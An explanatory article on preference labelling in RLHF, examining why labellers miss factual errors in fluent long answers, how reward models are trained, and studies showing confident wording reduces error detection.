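# Preference labelling of fluent long-form answers: factual accuracy, style and the limits of labellers' judgement

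## What a preference label records and what the labeller is asked to do

In preference labelling, a person (the labeller) reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The answers come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the record of the labeller's choice is a preference label. AI companies buy these labels in large quantities to train models to give the kind of answer people choose, and to rank finished models.

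In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results. The method addresses the problem of defining that reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that for many real tasks, users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. The paper proposed learning the reward from interaction with the user and then training the system to score well on it. Explaining a war to a student is one task where the reward is hard to define. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation, but most readers who see two will have an opinion about which is better.

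Labellers' preferences are harder to interpret when answers are long and fluent. An answer of several paragraphs contains many claims, and a sentence with a wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date. How well a label reflects accuracy therefore depends on the labeller's instructions and on what the labeller can tell from the text alone.

### Two answers on the Thirty Years' War

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain the Thirty Years' War and it produces two answers. Answer A has six paragraphs under clear headings and the assured tone of a textbook, but it dates the Battle of White Mountain to 1622. Answer B covers the same ground without headings and gives the correct date, 1620. Every other claim in both answers is true.

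Nothing in answer A looks wrong. The incorrect date it gives for the battle, 1622, falls early in the war, as the battle did, and the surrounding account is coherent. A labeller who knows the correct date will notice the mistake at once, but anyone else would have to stop at that sentence, out of several dozen, and look it up.

The labeller then gives a verdict, which can take several forms. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers choose the more helpful and honest of two responses from an early Anthropic model. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their scale had eight points and therefore no midpoint. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has offered a tie button. OpenAI's Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language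 models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. This speeds up the collection of comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip maker NVIDIA released openly. Labellers first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then picked one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or declared neither answer valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage labellers from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. This is sensible if the labeller can find the difference that matters. But a labeller who misses a wrong date, and so sees two sound accounts of the same war, must still pick a winner and has only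 style to go on.

### What labellers have to look up

Instructions differ a good deal on whether the labeller should check anything. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied two separate groups of crowdworkers and included each group's instructions in the appendix to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group rated pairs of answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. They were told to imagine having sent the prompt themselves and asked, "how happy would you be with each of the responses?" They were not told to check facts. The other group had to mark specific errors and was told to use Wikipedia or Google to find factual ones.

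The pay also differed, at 30 pence a pair for the overall rating and 60 pence for the error check. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour in every experiment, so a typical labeller giving overall ratings spent less than a minute and a half on each pair of answers, which is enough time to read them and form an impression.

Companies' instructions to labellers seldom become public, but some of Google's did. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported on documents for the people who rated answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Raters were told to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, and to judge this "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". They were also told that rating helpfulness required no rigorous fact check. They could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

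One worked example in those guidelines closely resembles the White Mountain pair. An answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, but it came out in 1988. The guidelines classed the error as minor in the context of the question. Google told Alba that ratings were by no means its only way of promoting accuracy, and that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, an outsider who sees only the finished label cannot tell which quality the labeller was rating.

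In NVIDIA's stricter guidelines, Wang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to search the internet whenever they were unsure about correctness. Labellers were to rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one, and to use "slightly better" only when the two answers did not differ in correctness.

Under these rules, a labeller who finds the wrong date has good grounds for marking answer B "much better", despite A's headings. By the standard of the *Moonwalker* example, the same labeller could call the date minor and choose A. Even the NVIDIA wording leaves some doubt, because "correct" and "incorrect" suit a question with a single answer better than six paragraphs of history with one wrong year. The duty to search also applies only when the labeller feels unsure, and a confident, plausible sentence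 gives no particular reason for doubt.

While labellers were producing the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, though outside high-stakes fields such as medicine or law they could still prefer a much more helpful answer to one that was only slightly more truthful. Identical labels from the project could therefore have been made under opposite priorities.

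Labellers may be asked to rate answers on subjects they don't know well. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors who rated Google's Gemini models could at first skip prompts outside their expertise. They were later reportedly told not to skip these prompts but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Such a note helps only if someone reads it before the rating goes into the training set.

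These documents are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Current instructions at the large companies may be stricter or looser than Google's were in 2023.

### From choices to scores

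A pile of individual choices is of little use for training until something turns it into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about a 0.69 probability that a labeller prefers A. Equal scores would give 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4.

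In practice nobody knows the scores in advance. A reward model, usually a language model with a modified output, takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the score. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 for a label favouring A and 1.17 for a label favouring B, so a label for B leads to a larger correction. Either way, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

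The reward model then replaces the labeller in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps. First, labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model produced answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The team used no human labels in that step, so if the reward model had learned to favour headings, no labeller would have corrected its scores.

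The other use of preference labels is to rank models, in which case r is the score of a whole model rather than a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues reported as their main result a win rate of about 85 per cent for their largest model's answers over those of the original GPT-3. They also ran separate tests of truthfulness, which were needed because when labellers of the same kind supply both the training data and the ranking, an error they cannot see lowers neither the reward nor the rank.

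The formula uses only which answer each labeller chose. If one labeller picks answer A for its headings, another because she misremembers the date of the battle as 1622, and a third because he found B dull, the formula treats their three votes the same. Graded scales also record how strong the preference was, though Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the grades to a win or loss before training. When Wang and colleagues instead weighted each pair by its grade, so that "much better" counted three times as heavily as "slightly better", their reward model's score rose from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

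The labellers also wrote down their reasons, which is rare, but training on those reasons did not help. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0. Collecting written reasons therefore does not by itself ensure that the score reflects them, though this was one dataset and one way of using the reasons, and RewardBench does not test historical dates.

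### Why comparing looked easier than writing

Labellers are asked to compare answers rather than write them because judging is easier than writing. Many people who could not write a decent sonnet can say which of two sonnets is better. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data. Comparing also saves labour, since six good paragraphs on the Thirty Years' War take far longer to write than to read. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

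The argument assumes that the labeller can recognise the better answer by reading it. This is nearly true for a poem. Lambert's *Lecture 8* slides, which accompany the textbook, open with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and a reader can choose between them without any outside information. According to the slides, developers use preferences when there is no right answer. In mathematics and code, by contrast, a program can often check the result without relying on anyone's taste.

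A long factual answer is partly a matter of preference and partly a matter of fact. No single text is the right explanation of the Thirty Years' War, so it seems natural to ask labellers which one they prefer. But each text is full of claims that are right or wrong, such as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. That date is easy to write down as a rule, but most people have no useful intuition about it, which is the reverse of what Bai and colleagues had in mind.

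Their way of choosing labellers reflects the same assumption. They conjectured that crowdworkers who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They assessed workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of those conversations, which were easy to judge by eye. This seems a reasonable way to assess taste, but it is a weak predictor of who will stop to check a date.

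Instructions can make up some of the difference. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They guessed that this was why their models became somewhat more honest. But a labeller can act on such an instruction only when the falsehood is visible, and the wrong year in answer A does not look like a lie.

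### Truer, more useful or more pleasant to read

A labeller who marks answer A as better may be judging which answer is more accurate, more useful or more pleasant to read. If the criterion is accuracy, the label is wrong, because the answers differ in one claim and B has it right. If the criterion is usefulness, the right choice depends on what the student needs. A's headings may better serve someone who wants an overview of the war before a lecture, while B will better serve someone about to copy dates into an essay. If the criterion is how pleasant the answer is to read, A is probably the right choice.

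The wording of the instruction favours one question over another but doesn't determine which one labellers answer. Asking people how happy they would be with an answer, as Hosking and colleagues did, allows all three. Asking for the more "helpful and honest" response combines two of them and gives no rule for when they conflict. Honesty is also hard to judge from a text, since the labeller has no access to whatever produced the sentence and can only judge whether it seems misleading. NVIDIA's ranked list comes closest to a rule, but it works only if the labeller has found the error.

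Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the labelling interface. These factors cannot be recovered from the number afterwards. If answer A contains a wrong date but scores high, the labellers may have cared about truth and missed the error, or they may equally have noticed it and cared more about the headings. Labellers who missed the error would need more time and a search engine, while those who noticed it would need a different instruction.

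Even a careful label is only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. If answer B were changed to put the battle in 1621, both answers would be wrong. The labeller would still have to pick one, and the dataset entry would look exactly like the entry for a pair in which the winner had every date right.

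## Why labellers miss factual errors in long answers

To find the wrong date for the Battle of White Mountain in answer A, a labeller has to identify the answer's individual claims and check them against an outside source. This is slow, and labellers usually have time to do only a small part of it for each comparison.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides checking and correcting an answer into eight steps and applies them to 94 answers, most of them from ChatGPT. The last two steps rewrite the answer. To choose between answers on accuracy, a labeller would first have to do something like the other six.

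To check a long answer, a labeller first has to split it into separate claims. Suppose answer A says of the battle, "It took place near Prague in 1622 and ended the Bohemian revolt." This sentence contains three claims, about a place, a year and a consequence, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The labeller also has to fill in context from the surrounding sentences, since nobody can look up "it took place in 1622" without knowing what "it" was. The *Factcheck-Bench* answers averaged 73 words and yielded 678 claims, about one for every ten words. At that rate, a 300-word answer would contain about 30 claims.

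Next, the labeller decides which claims to check. Very few can be ruled out immediately. The team counted 661 of the 678 as worth checking, and rated only 32 as unimportant to the answer. Checking only the claims that answer the question directly would save time but miss most of the errors. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional labellers judge 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were supplementary. Among the claims that the labellers could settle, about 22 per cent of each type were false. Because there were more supplementary claims, they made up 72 per cent of all the false ones.

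The labeller then needs a source that settles the particular claim, and a page on the right subject often doesn't. *Factcheck-Bench* describes a tool that found about five passages for each claim through Google. These passages were enough to decide 439 claims, but people had to search for evidence themselves for the other 222, a third of the total. Some of these claims concerned obscure matters, such as the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel. Niwa and colleagues supplied up to ten web pages per claim, all from sources such as ministries, newspapers and companies, and 29 per cent of the claims remained undecided.

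Finally, the labeller compares the claim with the source. A page that names Elon Musk as chief executive of SpaceX supports only part of the claim that he is its founder, chief executive and chief engineer. Sources can disagree, and a claim about who runs a company that was true last year may be false today.

A labeller can check the date of the Battle of White Mountain against any encyclopedia in seconds, but it is hard to know which sentence in a long answer needs checking.

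### Why a wrong date looks like a right one

Other faults are visible in the text itself. A fluent reader of English will notice the grammatical error in "The battle take place in 1620". If an answer dates the battle to 1620 in one paragraph and 1622 in another, the reader can see that at least one is wrong. A reader can also notice when an answer ignores half the question.

A labeller can't detect an isolated wrong date from the text alone. If answer A's date of 1622 were corrected to 1620, a labeller would have to remember the right date or look it up to know which version was correct.

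Readers can spot some wrong dates. A reader who knows that the war took place in the seventeenth century would notice that 1922 is wrong. Even 1622 would look odd if the answer also said that the emperor executed the leaders of the defeated revolt in 1621. These clues exist only when the error is large or another claim happens to conflict with it. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues note that language models' false claims are often so plausible that ordinary readers struggle to tell them from true ones.

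Factual errors remain even in professionally edited text. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections to newspaper articles. Such articles contain few grammatical errors but still get units and names wrong. The researchers then created realistic test cases and asked language models to mark the wrong words. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of only 52 per cent. This score combines the share of wrong words that the model marked with the share of its marks that were right. Marking the exact words is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but GPT-5.4 can also draw on far more facts than most labellers.

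People without professional training tend to check for general plausibility. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers and volunteers often relied on their general understanding and did not validate every detail. They were fastest at checking claims that common sense could settle, such as a report of a shark swimming on a freeway in Houston. A date that is wrong by two years will usually still seem plausible. The checkers' ratings of how difficult claims were also did not correspond well to how accurately they judged them.

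In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants who saw retrieved passages judged single claims more accurately than those who saw only the claim. Participants who saw an explanation written by a language model were also more accurate, and they worked faster. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than participants who had no help.

### The time and money a check takes

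*Factcheck-Bench* reports that, without its tool, checking took about an hour and a half for an answer of 120 words and more than four hours for one of 400. With the tool, an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. The checkers were students and academics familiar with fact-checking, and they also corrected the answers, so a labeller who only needs a verdict should be faster.

Niwa and colleagues gave their labellers a task closer to simply judging each claim, with the web pages already collected. Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50. The crowdworkers in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) took 85 seconds on average to judge whether a statement was true and supply a web address as justification. At these rates, checking two answers of 30 claims each would take between 85 minutes and three hours. At $2.50 a claim, it would cost $150.

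Preference labels are much cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of one human label at $0.67, based on Google Cloud's list price for labelling text. That figure was for comparing short summaries and excluded training and expert labellers. Hourly pay in recent projects has been moderate. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) paid about $18 and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) paid £10, both for work that included comparing two answers side by side. At $18 an hour, $0.67 would pay for a little over two minutes of work. Labellers who are paid a flat fee per pair, as Hosking's were, also earn less per hour each time they stop to look something up.

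Some labellers spend longer on a comparison than the three minutes that Google's contractors sometimes had. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 419 seconds, or seven minutes, for a plain choice between two long answers. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the labellers had the source document, which they were told to skim briefly. Even if reading took no time, seven minutes would be enough to check only two claims at the rate of Niwa's labellers, or five at the crowdworkers' rate.

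Some projects allow or encourage searches. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let labellers use search engines and advanced language models under strict guidelines, and *CriticEval* (2024) strongly urged them to verify facts online. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told people to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, which suits a study of how tastes differ. Even when searching is allowed, a labeller with a few minutes per pair will leave most of the claims unchecked.

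### A simplified model with 30 claims

A simplified model with invented numbers shows what a few checks can achieve. Two answers contain 30 claims each, of which one is false in the plain answer and three are false in the polished one. The labeller checks three randomly chosen claims in each answer and recognises any false claim among them.

The chance of finding the plain answer's only error is 3 in 30, or 10 per cent. For the polished answer, the labeller misses all three errors with a probability of

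27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 = 0.72

and so finds at least one 28 per cent of the time. The chance of finding no error in either answer is 0.90 × 0.72, or about 65 per cent.

In the model, a labeller who finds an error in only one answer chooses the other. If they find errors in both, they choose at random. If they find none, they judge by style and choose the polished answer 70 per cent of the time.

| What the labeller finds | Share of pairs | Chance of picking the polished answer | Polished answer's wins, as a share of all pairs |
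|---|---|---|---|
| No error in either answer | 64.8% | 70% | 45.4% |
| An error in the polished answer only | 25.2% | 0% | 0% |
| An error in the plain answer only | 7.2% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Errors in both | 2.8% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 54.0% |

The polished answer has three times as many errors and still wins 54 per cent of the comparisons, even though the labeller checks six claims per pair and counts every error they find against the answer. With a weaker preference for polish, of 60 per cent, the polished answer wins 47.5 per cent of the time. It wins more than half the comparisons once that preference exceeds about 64 per cent.

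Rarer errors strengthen the effect of style, because the labeller more often finds nothing and has only style to go on:

| False claims in the plain / polished answer | No error found in either | Polished answer wins, 70% pull | Polished answer wins, 60% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 9 | 24% | 35% | 33% |
| 1 / 3 | 65% | 54% | 47.5% |
| 0 / 1 | 90% | 63% | 54% |

In the last row, the plain answer is entirely correct and the polished one has a single false claim, as in the White Mountain pair. The labeller misses the false claim in nine pairs out of ten, and the polished answer wins at either strength of pull. Preference labels of this kind therefore become a worse guide to which answer is more accurate as models make fewer mistakes. Each wrong choice also does less harm, since the winner is worse by one claim rather than six.

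More checking would help. If the labeller checked ten claims in each answer instead of three, the polished answer's share in the 1 / 3 case would fall from 54 to 34 per cent. But at three minutes a claim, the twenty checks would take an hour per pair.

The model underestimates labellers in one way, because real people don't choose which claims to check at random. Someone who knows a little about the war may go straight to the doubtful date, or already know the right one. The model overestimates labellers in other ways. Real checks are often inconclusive, and a labeller who finds a wrong year may decide that it is minor, which is how Google's guidelines classed the error in the date of *Moonwalker*.

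### How often current models make false claims

How often models make errors determines which row of the table is realistic. Published error rates tend to come from older models than those in use, and many were measured on questions that researchers chose because they were hard.

Niwa and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the claims that could be settled in the answers they studied were false. At that rate, an answer with 30 such claims would contain about six false ones. But the answers came from eleven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and several small Japanese models, and the questions concerned subjects on which false information was already circulating. *MUCH* (2025) found at least one non-factual claim in 60.4 per cent of answers, and on average about half the claims in those answers were non-factual. It tested four small open models, so its results are weak evidence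 about large commercial ones.

The closest figures for more recent models come from programming. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist, using about 40,000 answers from each. The share of invented package names ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate in an earlier study of 2024 models was 3.59 per cent, so the best of the newer models did no better on this measure.

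If claims in long prose answers were false at the same rate, an answer with 30 claims would contain between one and one and a half false ones, close to the plain answer in the model. The analogy is loose because a package name is easy to invent, while the date of a well-known battle appears in thousands of texts that a language model has learned from. Errors are probably rarer than this on famous subjects and more common on obscure ones. The makers of all five models have also released newer ones since.

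### A direct test with hand-made errors

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people pick the more accurate of two long answers. They mainly wanted to see whether search tools improve AI judges, but they also had people label the same pairs. They suspected that a labeller faced with many factual statements would easily miss a wrong one and judge the quality of the writing instead.

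To build the LongFact pairwise dataset, the team took 100 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long factual answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice. They asked for five sentences in 80 cases and eight in the other 20. They then inserted one to three errors by hand into one answer in each pair, such as wrong numbers, names or dates, and tried to leave the style unchanged. This made the unaltered answer the correct choice in every pair.

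Three non-expert labellers judged every pair and declared a tie in 18 per cent of cases. When they chose an answer, they agreed with the reference label 76.83 per cent of the time. That is about 189 correct choices, 57 wrong ones and 54 ties out of 300 verdicts.

Labellers did much better than chance, but they failed to identify the more accurate answer in 37 per cent of cases. Some of their correct choices were probably lucky guesses. If the 57 wrong choices were guesses, roughly as many correct ones must have been guesses too. Subtracting these leaves 132 verdicts, or 44 per cent, in which the labeller detected a difference. This estimate is rough, because some labellers may have had a definite but mistaken reason for their choice. If labellers had had no tie option, as in NVIDIA's project, and had tossed a coin instead of declaring a tie, they would have chosen correctly about 72 per cent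 of the time.

One pair from the dataset concerns the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. One answer gives the tower nine storeys, including the bell chamber, and the other gives it eight. Either number looks plausible on its own, but a labeller who has read both answers may notice the disagreement and know what to look up. The answer with nine storeys also attributes the lean to unstable foundations and "possibly sabotage", and many readers would doubt the sabotage claim without consulting a source. The reference label favours the answer with eight storeys.

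The 30-claim model leaves out this kind of clue, which is strongest when the two answers are short and similar. In the White Mountain pair, the labeller would have to remember the year in answer A while reading about the battle in answer B, six paragraphs later. LongFact pairwise probably also had more errors per claim than usual. The nine-storey answer has about 200 words, or about 20 claims at the *Factcheck-Bench* rate, so one to three errors would make 5 to 15 per cent of its claims false.

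The study also minimised differences in style as far as it could. Both answers came from the same model and neither was more polished, so the result measures how well people detected errors when the answers differed in little else. The study did not test how people judge answers when the less accurate one also has better headings.

The reference labels are only probably right. Findeis and colleagues corrected the obvious errors they noticed in the unaltered answers, but GPT-4o-mini may have made others that they missed. If a labeller caught one of those, the reference label could have counted a correct judgement as wrong. The paper does not report the labellers' instructions, their pay, how long they took or whether they could search the web. If they could not search, 77 per cent is a fairly good result for memory and common sense. If they could, it suggests that many did not look up the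 claims that mattered.

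## How confident wording affects judgements of truth

The two White Mountain answers differ in tone, unlike the paired answers in Findeis's study, and a labeller who doesn't know the date may take answer A's assurance as a sign that it is correct. Hosking and colleagues tested this possibility in their paper's second experiment. They expected people to believe a statement more readily when it sounded confident, and suspected that complex language would have a similar effect by making the writer seem knowledgeable.

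### Assertive and cautious answers to the same prompts

The team had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, such as how to make sloe gin. They varied the models' style with instructions that the labellers never saw. For assertive outputs, they told a model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. For cautious ones, they asked for a defensive and uncertain reply, as if the topic were unfamiliar. They used one further instruction to ask for simple words suitable for a child, and another to ask for an expert's long words and technical terms. The models produced 1,500 outputs in total, including those from a baseline with no style instruction.

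Separate groups of crowdworkers again rated quality and marked errors. A third group rated assertiveness and complexity, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The two traits overlapped somewhat, since simple answers tended to seem less assertive.

An instruction can change what a model claims as well as how it sounds. The three authors therefore checked 300 outputs themselves, about 60 per instruction, for each type of error, and used the results to estimate the true error rates.

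| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the authors | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

The authors found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, more in the baseline answers and the most in the assertive ones. The cautious answers apparently had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' figures put the three in the opposite order, with the assertive answers as the most accurate. This was not because the model made fewer mistakes when told to write like an authority.

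A low error rate from the crowd can mean that an answer has few errors or that labellers missed many of them. Comparing the crowd's rate with the authors' can distinguish these cases. The crowd's rate was 57 per cent of the authors' for cautious answers, 21 per cent for the baseline and 9 per cent for assertive answers.

The crowdworkers also missed cases in which an answer misrepresented its own prompt, such as a summary that changed a detail of the article. They found this fault in 2.6 per cent of assertive answers, while the authors found it in 19.3 per cent. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5 and 14.6 per cent. A labeller could have caught these errors by rereading the prompt, without looking anything up. A confident tone may therefore make people read less closely, as well as influence their guesses about facts they don't know.

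The authors' figures are only an estimate of the truth. The authors designed the experiment and knew what it was meant to show, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They also checked few outputs. Their percentages correspond to about 12 faulty outputs out of 59 for the baseline, 14 out of 57 for the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one. The gap for assertive answers is 6 points wider than for the baseline, but with samples of this size the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The 17-point difference between assertive and cautious answers is about twice its standard error. The evidence that labellers miss more errors in assertive answers is therefore stronger when the comparison is with cautious answers than when it is with ordinary ones.

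The main results also exclude refusals. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, so the remaining cautious answers may have come from easier prompts. The authors report that including the refusals does not significantly change their conclusions. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may express confidence in less obvious ways.

### Why liking and assertiveness go together

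Answers rated as more assertive also received higher quality ratings. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53.

Labellers may have rewarded the assertive tone. But they may also have found good answers assertive because they were good, or some other feature may have affected both ratings. For example, one model, given the cautious instruction and asked about sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A labeller would have good reason to mark this answer low for quality, and would also rate it as unassertive.

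The researchers controlled the instructions but not the content of the answers. To measure the effect of tone alone, an experiment has to keep every claim the same and change only the words that express confidence.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of confident wording on 800 crowdworkers. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. The reasoning was hedged (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), neutral, or confident (with phrases such as "without doubt"). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The share who reported one was 50.4 per cent for the hedged version, 47.0 per cent for the neutral version and 40.5 per cent for the confident version.

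These figures include reasoning that had no errors, in which 15.5 per cent of participants still reported one. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. The confident tone may have made people less suspicious in general, rather than worse at recognising errors. Lower suspicion would still matter in preference labelling, because labellers would make fewer checks.

The confident tone did not increase participants' agreement with the verdict or their stated trust in the model, which counts against the idea that people believe whatever sounds sure. It may still affect trust indirectly, by making errors easier to miss. Participants who missed an error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors, while those who reported an error gave it an average of 1.99. However, people who already trusted the model may have checked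 the reasoning less carefully, so the comparison doesn't prove that missing an error preserved their trust.

The task was also quite different from checking historical facts. Participants could check an invented detail against the picture, whereas a labeller reading about the Battle of White Mountain has nothing on the page to check the year against.

### Plain statements and emphatic ones

An answer can sound confident without using words like "definitely". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined real preference datasets and found emphatic expressions in 2.72 per cent of the texts labellers chose and 2.95 per cent of those they rejected. If anything, labellers slightly disliked emphasis, but they did show a bias against expressions of uncertainty. This may help explain why, in Hosking's experiment, the cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings and the assertive ones scored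 only slightly above the baseline.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people would rely on an answer rather than which answer they liked. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. In English, they relied on emphatic replies 66 per cent of the time. Participants relied even more often on plain statements, such as "The answer is", and less often on hedged ones.

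So people already tend to accept statements worded as flatly as answer A's, that the battle took place in 1622. Adding "without doubt" might even make a reader wonder why the writer needed it.

Reliance on emphatic replies also varied by language, from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a phrase such as "I think" may be a weaker sign of doubt there. Labels combined from several languages could therefore reflect different reactions to what looks like the same degree of uncertainty.

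Relying on a confident answer is reasonable if confident answers are more likely to be accurate. Rathi and colleagues found only a weak connection between confidence and accuracy in the models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used emphatic wording, but two of Meta's Llama models were not significantly more or less accurate when they did so. GPT-4o's emphatic answers to multiple-choice questions were wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin. The researchers had prompted the models to express a degree of confidence, so these rates may not hold for answers given without such a prompt.

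### Easy reading and the truth effect

Smooth, confident prose might seem true because people often treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. This idea grew out of psychological research on repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts a 1977 study in which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had college students rate 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher validity ratings to statements that appeared in more than one session, whether they were true or false. This became known as the truth effect, or illusory truth effect. The usual explanation, which goes back to Reber and Schwarz in 1999, is that a repeated statement is easier to process and people mistake this ease for evidence that it is true.

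Ease of reading was once a more useful clue to truth than it is now. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that polished prose used to require education and editing, so it was a sign of competence, though an imperfect one. With a language model, people can now produce equally polished true and false accounts with almost no effort.

Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared human and AI texts in pairs and found the human text easier to read in only about 30 per cent of cases. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), readers preferred simple AI-written summaries of scientific papers to more complex human ones, and understood the science better after reading the AI summaries. Both results suggest that AI text is easy to process, but neither study tested whether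 this made people believe false claims.

Zhang and colleagues prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some of them true and others containing inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. The false summaries matched the true ones in length and tone. The 81 participants, none of whom claimed expert knowledge of the topics, rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Without any label or other help, they gave the false texts an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed".

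This shows that people can fail to tell true texts from false ones when both are polished, but not that the polish was responsible, because every text was equally polished. Testing that would have required clumsy versions of the same claims. The comparison also mixed accuracy with subject matter, since the unlabelled true text was always about quantum computing and the unlabelled false ones were about silk or matcha.

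*Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined what happened when AI systems passed a text from one to another many times, each rewriting it. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Their intentions to act on the information did not change as much. Rewriting made the hedged text both more assertive and more polished, so the study can't show how much of the gain in credibility came from fluency.

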